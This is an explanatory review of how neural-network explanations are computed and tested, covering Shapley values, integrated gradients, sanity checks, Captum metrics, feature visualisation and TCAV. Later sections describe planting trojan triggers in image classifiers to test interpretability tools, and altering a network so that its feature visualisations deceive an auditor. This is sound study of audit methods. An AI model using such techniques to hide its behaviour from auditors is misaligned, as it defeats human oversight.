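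Lloyd Shapley published a method in 1953 for dividing a shared cost or gain among the members of a group. Applied to a model, it starts with no inputs present, adds them one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. It then averages the changes over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in the set S are present. The sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

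For x₁·x₂, the inputs can be added in two orders. If x₁ comes first, it changes nothing because x₂ is still 0, and x₂ then raises the output by 1. If x₂ comes first, x₁ raises the output by 1 instead. Each input's average is 1/2, the same as for integrated gradients.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They noticed that LIME, DeepLIFT and several other methods all explain a prediction as a constant plus one score for each input. In SHAP, the constant is the model's average prediction, and the scores add up to the difference between that average and the prediction being explained.

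Computing Shapley values exactly is rarely practical. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that a 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 inputs, and the number of possible orders is 10,000 factorial. Lundberg and Lee's main shortcut, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does, but replaces LIME's distance-based weights with this formula, where M is the number of parts and |z| is how many of them are present:

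π(z) = (M − 1) / [ (M choose |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|) ]

The weight is infinite when every part is present or every part is missing, so the linear model must match the true output exactly in both cases. For x₁·x₂, this rules out the fit that predicted 3/4. x₁ and x₂ each get a score of 1/2, and there is no σ to choose.

### Why the baseline matters

If the baseline changes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) while the function and input stay the same, x₁ is 1 at both ends of the line. It does not change, so its integrated gradients score is 0. The gradient for x₂ is 1 along the whole line, so x₂ scores 1.

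Both sets of scores are correct. Scores measured from the baseline (0, 0) divide the credit for turning on both switches, while scores measured from (1, 0) give the effect of turning on the second switch when the first is already on. The statement "x₂ contributed 1" is therefore incomplete without the baseline.

For this function, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree at every baseline. If there are several baselines, a tool can average the scores:

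| Baseline | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Average over all four combinations of 0 and 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

The last two rows follow from an example in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019). Suppose half the examples in the data are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), so the two inputs always match. A tool that draws whole examples as baselines produces the fourth row. A tool that draws each input separately also gets the baselines (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data, and produces the fifth row.

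Shrikumar and colleagues suggested that users choose a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA sequences, they used either the typical frequencies of the four letters or shuffled versions of the sequence. Sundararajan and Najmi considered a rejected loan applicant. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets a score of 0, so the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. For the same reason, an average person is a poor baseline for some purposes. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that someone of exactly average height and weight would get a score of 0 for both, however heavily the model relies on them.

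Lundberg and Lee's formal definition of SHAP doesn't require a single baseline. For a set S of known inputs, v(S) is the model's average output among cases that share those inputs' values. When inputs are correlated, however, this can give a nonzero score to an input the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi described a model that computes y² and ignores x. In their data, x is 5 only when y is 5, so knowing that x is 5 reveals y. At (5, 5), this version of SHAP gives x and y equal scores of about 11.25. An auditor checking that a lending model ignored a forbidden characteristic could wrongly conclude that the model used it.

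The score for x is reasonable if the user wants to know about the data, because x does help to predict the output, but it is false as a statement about the model. A fixed baseline avoids this error, but it can require running the network on unrealistic mixtures of inputs, which Sundararajan and colleagues suspected could distort the scores.

### What the axioms guarantee

Nobody has a list of correct scores for a real network. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that experiments couldn't easily separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network, or from the effects of feeding the network strange images. They proposed judging methods by axioms instead, including these three:

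- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline.
- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. A companion axiom gives a score of zero to any feature that the function doesn't depend on.
- **Implementation invariance:** if two networks give the same output for every possible input, they get the same scores.

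Plain gradients violate sensitivity, as the saturated example shows. Occlusion and gradient × input violate completeness on x₁·x₂. DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues showed this with two small networks which, for inputs of zero or more, compute:

- max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂)
- max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − x₂)

The two networks always give the same output. For the input (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP among the methods that also satisfy implementation invariance. Deep SHAP, a faster version of SHAP for neural networks, does not. Sundararajan and Najmi noted that when a network computes x₁·x₂·x₃, with all inputs at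 1 and a baseline of zeros, Deep SHAP gives the largest score to whichever input the network multiplies in last.

Methods that satisfy the same axioms can still give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that integrated gradients is the only method based on a single path from baseline to input that also treats interchangeable inputs equally, but Shapley values, which average over many paths, satisfy the same axioms. For a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives scores of 1 and 0, while Shapley values give 1/2 and 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring either answer was "somewhat subjective".

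Lundberg and Lee similarly claimed that SHAP is the only method that satisfies three properties. One is essentially completeness. Another, consistency, requires that an input's score not fall when the model changes so that the input's contribution grows or stays the same. Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample: a method that always adds the inputs in the same order satisfies all three properties, yet for x₁·x₂·x₃ it gives nearly all the credit to the third input. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) repairs the result by adding a restricted form of symmetry. The corrected theorem still applies only after someone has decided what it means for an input to be missing, and most of the disagreement is about that decision.

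Completeness is still useful, because a total that doesn't match the change in output reveals an error in the calculation. But it barely limits how the total can be divided among the inputs. The first three rows of the table each add up to 1 but divide it in three different ways.

### What a correct score leaves out

When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, setting either or both to 0 lowers the output of x₁·x₂ by 1. To match these effects, each input would need a score of 1, but the two scores would also have to add up to 1, which is impossible. Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this for the methods they studied, which included occlusion, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Unless a network behaves linearly, the scores from these methods cannot correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of inputs.

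As a result, quite different functions can have the same scores. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each switch a score of 1/2, whether the lamp's switches are in series or in parallel. Someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell whether the network needed both inputs or whether either one was enough.

The scores reveal even less about the steps in between. A network could compute x₁·x₂ by multiplying the inputs directly, or it could use sums, differences and squares:

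x₁ · x₂ = [ (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² ] / 4

The two calculations always give the same result, so any method that satisfies implementation invariance must give them the same scores. The axiom keeps irrelevant details of a network's construction out of the explanation, but it also leaves out the algorithm. DeepLIFT's scores can change with the algorithm, but they are still only numbers attached to inputs and don't describe the algorithm's steps. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network". A heat map over a Pomeranian's face could come from a network that detects eyes and a muzzle and then combines them, or from one that mostly responds to fur.

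## Did the scores reflect what the network computed?

Nobody knows the correct scores for a real network, so researchers had to test attribution methods indirectly. They scrambled a network's weights to see whether the attribution map changed, deleted the pixels that a method ranked highest, or planted a fault and checked whether the map showed it.

### Scrambling the network

An explanation of a network should change when the network does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two ways. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the top down, and compared each new saliency map with the original. The second trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

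Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, also failed.

In the integrated gradients and gradient × input maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. Both methods multiply by the input, so the picture itself remains visible in the maps. But the signs of the scores were scrambled. When the researchers compared signed scores, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

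Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a network. Its output looked much like the maps from guided backpropagation. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird", so people who judge maps by eye can easily approve one that has nothing to do with the network.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of pictures could have produced these failures. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the picture. Even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, in which case a good method should give similar maps before and after training. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network had to ignore part of the picture. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as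 an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, and plain gradients did the same. They relied on example maps, but these are enough to show that the test's result depends on the task.

The test also has a problem with noise. Adebayo and colleagues had partly measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which estimates how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. The index includes this factor:

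(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated random noise, their covariance is about zero, so the index is close to zero too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that noise can therefore get close to the best possible score on the test, although it explains nothing about the network.

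They also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are scrambled. If the lower layers of a network do not respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of weights in the upper layers can make the lake affect the output. In a different test, they replaced the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of the order in the scrambling test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also clearly beat both. LRP passes the output score backwards through the layers, and several members of the team had helped to invent it.

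Binder and colleagues still accepted that an explanation should change when the weights change. They recommended using the scrambling test only to check whether an explanation responds at all, not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, since passing is a low bar, though a failure is still a reason to investigate.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct test is to delete the pixels that a method ranks highest and measure how much the network's accuracy falls. But the altered pictures differ from the training data, which could itself cause errors. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs damaged in the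 same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there.

Their benchmark, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), therefore trains a new network each time:

1. Use one attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image.
2. Replace a share of the top-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a network from scratch on the damaged images and measure its accuracy. Repeat this five times and take the average.
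4. Compare the result with the accuracy after replacing randomly chosen pixels.

Deleting the pixels that a good method ranks highest should lower accuracy more than deleting pixels at random. On ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random choice and often did worse. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't beat random choice either. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy estimates before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance, both beat it by a wide margin. Hooker and colleagues couldn't fully explain why, but they noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others scattered their deletions across the picture.

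That observation suggests a weakness in the benchmark. Neighbouring pixels usually contain similar information, so a new network can compensate for scattered missing pixels more easily than for a missing object. ROAR may therefore partly measure how tightly a method's top-ranked pixels cluster.

Later work supports this suspicion. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes a ROAR run on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. With integrated gradients, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed, whereas Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, was among the best methods. When the researchers smoothed the maps from their own method, its result improved to match Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a related benchmark, ROAD. Blurring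 a map adds no information about the network, so a benchmark that favours blurring measures something besides faithfulness.

ROAR is also limited because it tests a new network, which may use different evidence from the one that the maps were meant to explain. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a method removed a bird perfectly, for example, the network might recognise the bird-shaped gap. Doing worse than random choice is a bad sign for integrated gradients, but it doesn't prove that the scores were wrong about the original network.

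### Planting a fault

If researchers build a fault into a network, they know at least part of what a correct map should show. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) with a network that told birds from dogs. They pasted every bird in the training data onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network sorted pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the backgrounds.

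All 15 attribution methods placed some importance on the background. Thirteen had an SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70 when compared with an ideal map, which has all the importance on the background and none on the animal. The other two, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, scored 0.063 and 0.075. These two also did best on ROAR. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a more lenient standard, but that standard was partly based on each method's own map of the empty background, so a high score partly reflects similarity between the method's own maps.

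The maps were worse at revealing other faults. Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label and compared the maps for those pictures with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two sets of maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps gave little sign of which pictures had the wrong label.

They also reset the weights of VGG-16, an image classifier, as a coding error might. The scores from guided backpropagation and several related methods, including some versions of LRP, hardly changed when the upper layers did. The team cited a mathematical proof by other researchers that supports the same conclusion. Yona and Greenfeld's objection about the choice of task therefore doesn't fully answer the evidence against these methods.

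In a last test, the researchers gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. With plain gradients, the resulting maps looked similar to those from a network trained on clothing (average SSIM 0.70), but the pixel rankings were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.001).

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 "trojans", which are hidden rules that make a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears. For example, a smiley-face emoji anywhere in a photograph made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. The researchers tested 16 attribution methods from Captum on the trojans triggered by a small patch. Using 100 photographs and two networks, they measured how closely each method's map matched the position of the patch.

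Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME and three other methods did slightly better than it on average, but the remaining ten, including integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, did not.

The test favoured the tools in some ways. The researchers already had pictures containing the trigger, and networks usually learn trojans more strongly than naturally occurring mistakes. The trigger was also a compact square, which suits occlusion because that method is known to have trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations. But the measure penalised any map that marked only a few decisive pixels inside the patch. Casper and colleagues were unsure how strongly a failure on their benchmark counted against a tool.

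An attribution map can reveal a trigger only in a picture that contains it, and outside a test an engineer may not have such a picture. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine tools that construct or search for images likely to set off a fault. For each tool, they showed the results to 100 people and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People did better than that with the best tools, but no tool reached 50% on average, and none worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture.

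No single method was best across the planted-fault tests either. In another network with a planted correlation, described in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023), a combination of SmoothGrad-Squared and integrated gradients beat integrated gradients alone. That fits the ROAR results but not the very low scores for SmoothGrad-Squared on the sky and bamboo pictures.

### Infidelity and maximum sensitivity

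Captum includes two metrics that need neither retraining nor a planted fault. Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict what happens when the input changes:

infidelity = average of [ I·Φ(x) − (F(x) − F(x − I)) ]²

F is the network, Φ(x) is the list of scores for input x, and I is a list of randomly drawn changes to x. The measure compares I·Φ(x), the drop in output predicted from the scores, with F(x) − F(x − I), the actual drop. The best possible result is zero. Some methods, such as integrated gradients, already multiply by the distance from the baseline when computing their scores. For these, Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced I in I·Φ(x) with a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs are reset to the baseline.

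The result depends on which changes the user tries. For the function x₁·x₂, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros, the squared errors are:

| Method | Scores | Set one input to 0 | Set both inputs to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

Gradient × input will seem perfect to a user who changes one input at a time, but someone who changes both together will prefer integrated gradients.

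Small changes also make low infidelity easy to achieve, because most functions are nearly linear over a short distance. If the scores for x₁·x₂ are plain gradients and each input changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.03, the average infidelity is 0.00000081. If both inputs change by 1, it is 1. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used changes on a scale of 0.03 for six short film reviews and got an infidelity of 0.00 for each. Even zero infidelity for every possible change would show only that the scores predict the output, not how the network computes it.

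Maximum sensitivity measures how much the scores themselves change when the input changes slightly:

maximum sensitivity = max over y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖Φ(x)‖

Here y is any input within a small distance r of x, and ‖ ‖ measures the size of a list of numbers. A low value means the explanation is stable, but a method that gave the same scores for every input would get a perfect 0. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), infidelity rose sharply once two or three layers had random weights. Maximum sensitivity hardly changed, even though the network had stopped working.

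Instability is still a practical problem. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019) showed that two images could look the same to a person and get the same label from a network, yet have very different maps. Captum estimates maximum sensitivity from randomly chosen nearby inputs, so it may miss rare cases like these. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

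An unstable map may nevertheless be faithful. If the network's own calculation changes sharply between two similar images, an accurate explanation should change too.

Researchers haven't settled on better measures since then. Afful (2025) noted that the field still lacked standard ways to evaluate explanations, and presented *ExplainBench*, a software package for comparing explanations of models' decisions about crime, income and loans. It measures how well an explanation approximates the model, how many inputs the explanation uses and how stable it is. Two of these measures closely resemble Captum's.

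### What the theorems rule out

People often use a score to infer how changing an input would affect the output, for example whether a higher income would have improved a loan applicant's chances. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that scores from integrated gradients and SHAP cannot be relied on for this without further assumptions about the model.

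Two functions of a single input show why:

f(x) = x
g(x) = min(3x, 2 − x)

The functions f and g both equal 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at x = 1. Since x is the only input, completeness gives it a score of 1 in both cases. But a slight increase in x from 1 raises f and lowers g. The score reflects the total change in output from the baseline to x = 1, so it does not show how the output would respond to a small further change in x.

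The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would have had on its own. For any yes-or-no question about how the output responds to one input near its current value, the theorem gives this limit:

success rate when the answer is yes + success rate when the answer is no ≤ 1

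Each success rate is for the worst model that fits the description. A rule based on the scores can't guarantee a better total than flipping a coin, which gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question, and that the model could be any of a wide family of piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition.

The failures that the proof shows are possible might be less common in networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, with ten networks for each. They checked whether each method's scores could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much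 better on some of the tables. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the tests were about single pixels, while people usually read a heat map by region.

Such mistakes could matter in medicine. Bilodeau and colleagues cited a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry requirements had no effect on patients' survival. By their theorem, a Shapley value of zero doesn't justify that conclusion.

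Other theorems concern correlated inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each input separately can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It also proves a more positive result for methods that score groups of inputs together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair in order) at once. If two inputs contain nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on different ones, so a faithful ranking may change after retraining. The paper includes a computer-checked proof in the proof language Lean.

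### Where attribution held up

Attribution works when the model is simple or the question is narrow. All the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues tested recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly. The plain gradient, wherever it exists, correctly shows whether a tiny change to one input would noticeably affect the output, while SHAP and integrated gradients can still get this wrong. Gradients probably did well on some tabular datasets because networks trained on simple tables may be close to linear.

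With images, the tools worked best on coarse questions about which part of the image mattered. Saliency maps could show that a network was using the background, and occlusion could find one decisive patch. Both uses required a picture that contained the problem and a person to check the finding, for instance by changing the background and running the network again.

To learn how specific changes to an input affect the output, Bilodeau and colleagues recommended running the model many times instead of using the scores. In their example, a watermark covers ten pixels and the model's output cannot change faster than its inputs. About 20,000 runs would give a better than 90% chance of detecting whether a 5% change in those pixels could move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs tested, so the method is practical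 for a small watermark but not for every pixel in a photograph.

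## How did tools show what a single neuron responds to?

Even a tool that scores hidden neurons, such as Captum, doesn't show what makes them activate. The simplest way to find out is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, record a neuron's activation on each one, and look at the photographs that activated it most. In convolutional networks, researchers usually treated a whole feature map as one neuron and averaged its activations.

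Photographs that strongly activate a neuron can be misleading, because some things nearly always appear together. If the top photographs all show dogs' faces, the neuron might respond to the whole face or only to the eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argued in *Feature Visualization* that generating an image from scratch could separate what activates the neuron from what merely appears alongside it. If only the eyes matter, the generated image need not include the rest of the face.

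### Generating an image from noise

Feature visualisation relies on gradients with respect to pixels, as saliency maps do, but uses them to change the image:

1. Start with random noise.
2. Compute the gradient of the neuron's activation h with respect to every pixel.
3. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Repeat, typically for a few thousand steps.

In its simplest form, each step is:

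new x = x + η · ∂h/∂x

Here x is the image and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ from two pixels that both start at 0.5, so its activation is 0.5. The gradient is (2, −1). With η = 0.1, the pixels become 0.7 and 0.4, and the activation rises to 1.0. If the pixels must stay between 0 and 1, repeated steps bring the first pixel to 1 and the second to 0.

In a deep network, this procedure alone produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert didn't fully understand why, though they traced part of the problem to layers that shrink the image and leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They combined two remedies:

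- **Random transformations.** Before each step, the program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place no longer helps.
- **Fourier parameterisation.** Any image is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine. The program adjusts the strength of each wave instead of each pixel, after rescaling them so that all frequencies carry equal energy. The images that excite the neuron most remain the same, but the process builds up fine patterns more slowly.

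A single generated image may also show only one of the things that excite a neuron. To find others, the program can generate m images together and penalise them for being alike:

maximise h(x₁) + … + h(xₘ) − λ · Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b)

The sum runs over all pairs of different images. Each G is a table recording which feature maps are active together in one image, cos measures how similar two tables are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

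The penalty for similar images helped correct a wrong guess about one neuron in InceptionV1. A single generated image had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the varied images had no eyes, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that it responded mostly to fur texture. Photographs that excited the neuron broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. But the penalty can also add irrelevant details. Another neuron's varied images showed cats, foxes and cars, with no obvious common theme.

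Stronger constraints make the images more realistic but can also make them harder to interpret. For example, if a program generates the images with a second network trained on photographs, it may be unclear which details come from that network and which come from the one under study.

### Lucid, activation atlases and Microscope

Google released the code for these methods in early 2018 as Lucid, a library with notebooks that ran in a browser. Version 0.3 offered the same commands for 27 vision models, according to nbviewer's *Lucid Modelzoo*. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues used generated images as a visual dictionary. For a photograph of a Labrador, a user saw pictures that resembled a floppy ear, a snout or fur, rather than a list of numbered neurons and their activations. The researchers preferred pictures to words because InceptionV1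 had several floppy-ear detectors that differed in droopiness and length, which a short label would not capture.

Neurons rarely act alone, however. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, compared looking at single neurons to studying the alphabet without seeing any words. Their activation atlas shows combinations of neurons that commonly occur:

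1. Run one million photographs through the network, and record the activations of all neurons in one layer at one random position in each photograph.
2. Arrange the million lists of activations on a flat map so that similar lists are close together.
3. Divide the map into a grid and average the lists in each cell.
4. Generate an image for each average, and label it with the category that it most supports.

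The atlas for one middle layer of InceptionV1 had regions for animal heads, fur, water, plants, text and people. A version comparing grey whales with great white sharks included an image that resembled both a shark's mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. When Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to "great white shark". They tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and about two in five attempts produced the intended misclassification. OpenAI, which worked on the atlases with Google, reported that adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan made the network classify it as a wok 45% of the time.

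These experiments are good evidence that the atlas can suggest useful hypotheses, because the researchers used it to predict a mistake and then produced that mistake in photographs. But Carter and colleagues chose promising comparisons by hand, and not every picture led to a working patch. The map also depends on the sample of photographs and the layout settings, and flattening it hides possible combinations of neurons that don't appear in the sample.

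In April 2020 OpenAI released Microscope, a website with pictures of every significant layer and neuron in eight vision models, including InceptionV1 and AlexNet. Users chose a location in the network and a technique for viewing it (InfoQ, 2020). For a given neuron, the site could show generated images, the photographs that activated it most, and plots of its response to families of artificial images.

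Users didn't have to write or run any code. Looking up a neuron took seconds instead of minutes, and generating all the pictures independently could take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor. OpenAI said this speed had helped its researchers discover unexpected features, such as neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture. Each neuron also had its own web address, so if a researcher claimed that one neuron detected cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector, colleagues could open all three and check. The pictures could support the claim about what each neuron detected, but not the claim that the car neuron combined the other two, because they didn't show how the neurons were connected.

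OpenAI's announcement of Microscope was still online in August 2026, but it is unclear whether the site itself still works. Lucid's developers have archived it, and ecosyste.ms lists its last change as February 2023. Lucid never moved to TensorFlow 2, but volunteers adapted it for PyTorch as Lucent. Shin's *Feature Visualization* offers a newer interactive site with more than 1,500 InceptionV1 neurons, which was online in June 2026.

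### Matching neurons to known concepts

Someone still has to look at each generated image and decide what it means. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step with photographs that came with labels marking the area of each object, part, material and colour. Their program marks the areas where a neuron responds most strongly, compares them with the labelled areas for every concept, and gives the neuron the label that fits best. The measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU):

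IoU = area marked by both / area marked by either

One neuron in the classifier ResNet-152 received the label "house" with an IoU of 0.142, which means that its strongest responses and the labelled houses shared only about 14% of the total area they covered. "House" may have been the best available label, but the score is too low to call the neuron a reliable house detector. The method also can't find a concept that the labels don't include. More generally, Bau and colleagues found that single neurons matched recognisable concepts more often than random combinations of neurons did.

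A concept may also be spread over many neurons. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced, starts from a concept that the user chooses. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of asking whether the concept "woman" affects a network's score for "doctor", which a heat map can't answer. The procedure, which *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) also sets out, works like this:

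1. Collect pictures with and without the concept, and record the activations of one layer for each.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction that leads most directly from "without" to "with" is the concept vector v.
3. For every picture that the network labels "doctor", compute how the score would change if the activations moved slightly along v:

sensitivity = v · (gradient of the "doctor" score with respect to the activations)

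4. Average the results, and use a statistical test to compare them with results for random pictures.

With two neurons, a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient of (2, −1), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. This is positive, so moving the activations towards "woman" would raise the score for "doctor". Another version of TCAV reports how often the sensitivity is positive rather than its average.

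*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* reports evidence that the vectors matched their intended concepts, and uses the vectors to study standard image classifiers and a medical one. TCAV lets users test a suspicion without retraining the network. But they need to have the suspicion first, and the pictures they choose determine what v means. If all the pictures of women were taken outdoors, v could partly represent the outdoors.

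### Could people predict a neuron's response?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether generated images help people understand neurons in InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a neuron and nine that had the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. The example images were generated in some trials and photographs in others.

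In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with photographs. Without any examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people found a larger gap, with 72% correct for generated images and 91% for photographs. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than others, and choosing neurons with especially clear generated images made little difference.

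The test favoured photographs in one way, because the two images people had to judge were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that explanations are meant to show how a network handles natural images. They had also made the task easy by choosing photographs from the extremes of each neuron's range of responses, so even 82% may overstate how well people would do with more ordinary photographs.

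*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) directly tested the claim that generated images reveal what causes a neuron to respond. Participants saw the same photograph with a square covering different parts of it, and predicted which square would lower the neuron's activation more. People who know that a neuron responds to a dog's eyes and not its whole face should be able to predict this. The 323 online participants were right 68% of the time with generated images, 66–67% with different kinds of photographs, and 60% with no examples. The generated images helped a little, but their supposed advantage over photographs didn't appear.

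Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the earlier choice between two photographs with nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses about 767 neurons. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. For every network, photographs helped people more than generated images did. People were right about 80% of the time with photographs, but accuracy fell sharply when the two choices were less extreme.

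### When generated images mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a developer could alter a network so that its feature visualisations showed almost anything. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguished photographs from the images produced during feature visualisation. One altered neuron responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation showed a doughnut. They could also make the visualisations show the Mona Lisa. Altering every neuron in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%, so an outside auditor who relied on the visualisations could easily miss the change.

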